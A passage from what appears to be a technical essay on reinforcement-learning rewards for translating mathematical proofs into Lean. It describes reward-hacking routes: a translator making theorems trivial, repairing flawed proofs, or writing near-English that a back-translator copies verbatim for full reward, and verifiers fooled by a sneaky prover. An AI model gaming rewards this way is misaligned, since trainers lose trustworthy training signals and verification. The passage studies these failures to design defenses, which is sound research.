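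They also give an example of a mistranslation that makes a theorem trivial to prove. The problem asks for a proof that a certain sequence is arithmetic, but an earlier translator put the conclusion among the assumptions, so the theorem became "if the sequence is arithmetic, it is arithmetic". If the meaning check misses such a statement, the translator will be rewarded when the statement is proved.

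The evidence doesn't establish that Mathesis learned to write easier theorems. Three of the provers already did better on its statements before the proof-success training, and that training raised the share of statements that passed both the syntax and meaning checks on the first attempt from 45% to 50%. On miniF2F, provers never solved a higher share of machine-written statements than of human-written ones. A human audit of the statements that became provable only after this training would show how many had become easier and how many more accurate.

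#### A round trip

Cycle-consistency training takes a different approach and does without a judge. Shebzukhov (2026), in *Improving Lean4 Autoformalization via Cycle Consistency Fine-tuning*, trained a model with 2 billion parameters to translate a statement s into Lean. A frozen second model translated the code back into English, giving s′, and the reward was

r = cos(e(s), e(s′)),

where e turns a text into an embedding and the cosine measures how similar two embeddings are. The average score on unseen statements rose from 0.513 to 0.669, and on a set of Putnam competition problems from 0.422 to 0.561.

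This reward may discourage repairs only weakly. A corrected number would also appear in the back-translation, but two sentences that differ in one number may have almost the same embedding, so differences in wording could affect the reward more than the repair does. *FormaRL*'s judge could give a repair no credit, but only if it detects the changed number.

The round trip also has a loophole, because Shebzukhov's reward didn't require the code to compile. The translator sometimes wrote something close to English instead of Lean, and it earned the full reward when the back-translator copied this text word for word. The same back-translator computed the test scores, so part of the reported improvement may come from this loophole. Shebzukhov recommends adding Lean's check to the reward, which would close the loophole.

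*NL2Lean* (Fang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward that combines a round trip, a compilation check and two comparisons with a reference translation. One comparison measures how many terms the translation shares with the reference in the same order, and the other counts the edits needed to turn the translation into the reference. With planted errors, the altered Lean code could serve as the reference. But a translation that changes 16 back to 14 would be only one edit away from it, while a faithful translation with different variable names could be dozens of edits away. The reward would have to give extra weight to the altered detail.

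#### The policy's own reward

The worst choice would be to give the translator the same reward as the policy, 1 whenever Lean accepts the code. Both models would then benefit whenever the translator repaired a flawed proof. For a fixed theorem, the translator could earn the maximum reward by ignoring the prose and proving the theorem itself. If it also writes the statement, it could translate every text into a trivial theorem. The verifier that Anil and colleagues trained with a cooperative prover learned to accept every false claim although its objective was to judge claims correctly, an objective that a translator with the policy's reward wouldn't have.

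### Adversarially trained reward models

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to find answers that fool a reward model, then adds them to the model's training data. It reports that the resulting reward models are harder to exploit and produce better policies.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) combines several kinds of adversarial training and trains Llama policies against the resulting reward models. These policies tended to drift less from their starting point than policies trained against an ordinary reward model, and they drifted least when the adversarial training was strongest. With the strongest version, a language-model judge preferred the trained policy's answers 57.7% of the time and the original 8-billion-parameter model's answers 37.3% of the time.

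The original model had no such training, so that comparison measures the benefit of the whole training process rather than how much an adversarially trained reward model adds over an ordinary one. Lower drift doesn't prove less exploitation, since a policy can also stay close to its starting point because it learned little from the reward. The preference figure makes that explanation less likely, but it again depends on a language-model judge.

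### What it costs

A translator trained to preserve errors may also reject more sound proofs. In the earlier example, 25% of sound texts and 40% of flawed ones passed. Suppose adversarial training reduces these rates to 15% and 10%. The policy's training would then favor sound texts, a large improvement. But the chance that none of eight sound proofs passes, leaving the group with no training signal, rises from 10% to 27%. Training the translator on each altered proof together with its sound original should limit this loss, because the translator then gets no reward for breaking both.

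The process can also be unstable. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) attributes this to training the policy against a series of different reward models, which makes it harder for the policy to converge. The design of the reward also matters. When Kirchner and colleagues gave their prover the verifier's score if its solution matched its role, and a fixed penalty otherwise, the sneaky prover didn't take steadily longer to succeed from round to round. They suspect that helpful and sneaky solutions quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could learn to recognize the style instead of the errors. They got better results by penalizing every solution that scored below average, even if it matched its role.

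A translator could take the same shortcut if all its flawed examples came from one model and all its sound ones from another. Planting errors in sound texts avoids this, because the sound and flawed versions share a style. Training on both planted errors and errors from a sneaky policy would cover more kinds of flaw than training on either alone.

More rounds of training can't guarantee that a translator will preserve kinds of error it hasn't seen. Progress on one kind may not carry over to another, as ProofBridge's poor results on gaps showed. A trainer can test this by leaving one kind of error, such as missing cases, out of the translator's training. The trainer then freezes the translator, trains a new policy against it, and has readers count how many accepted proofs omit a case. If that number grows as quickly as with the old translator, the adversarial training has protected only against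 the errors it included.
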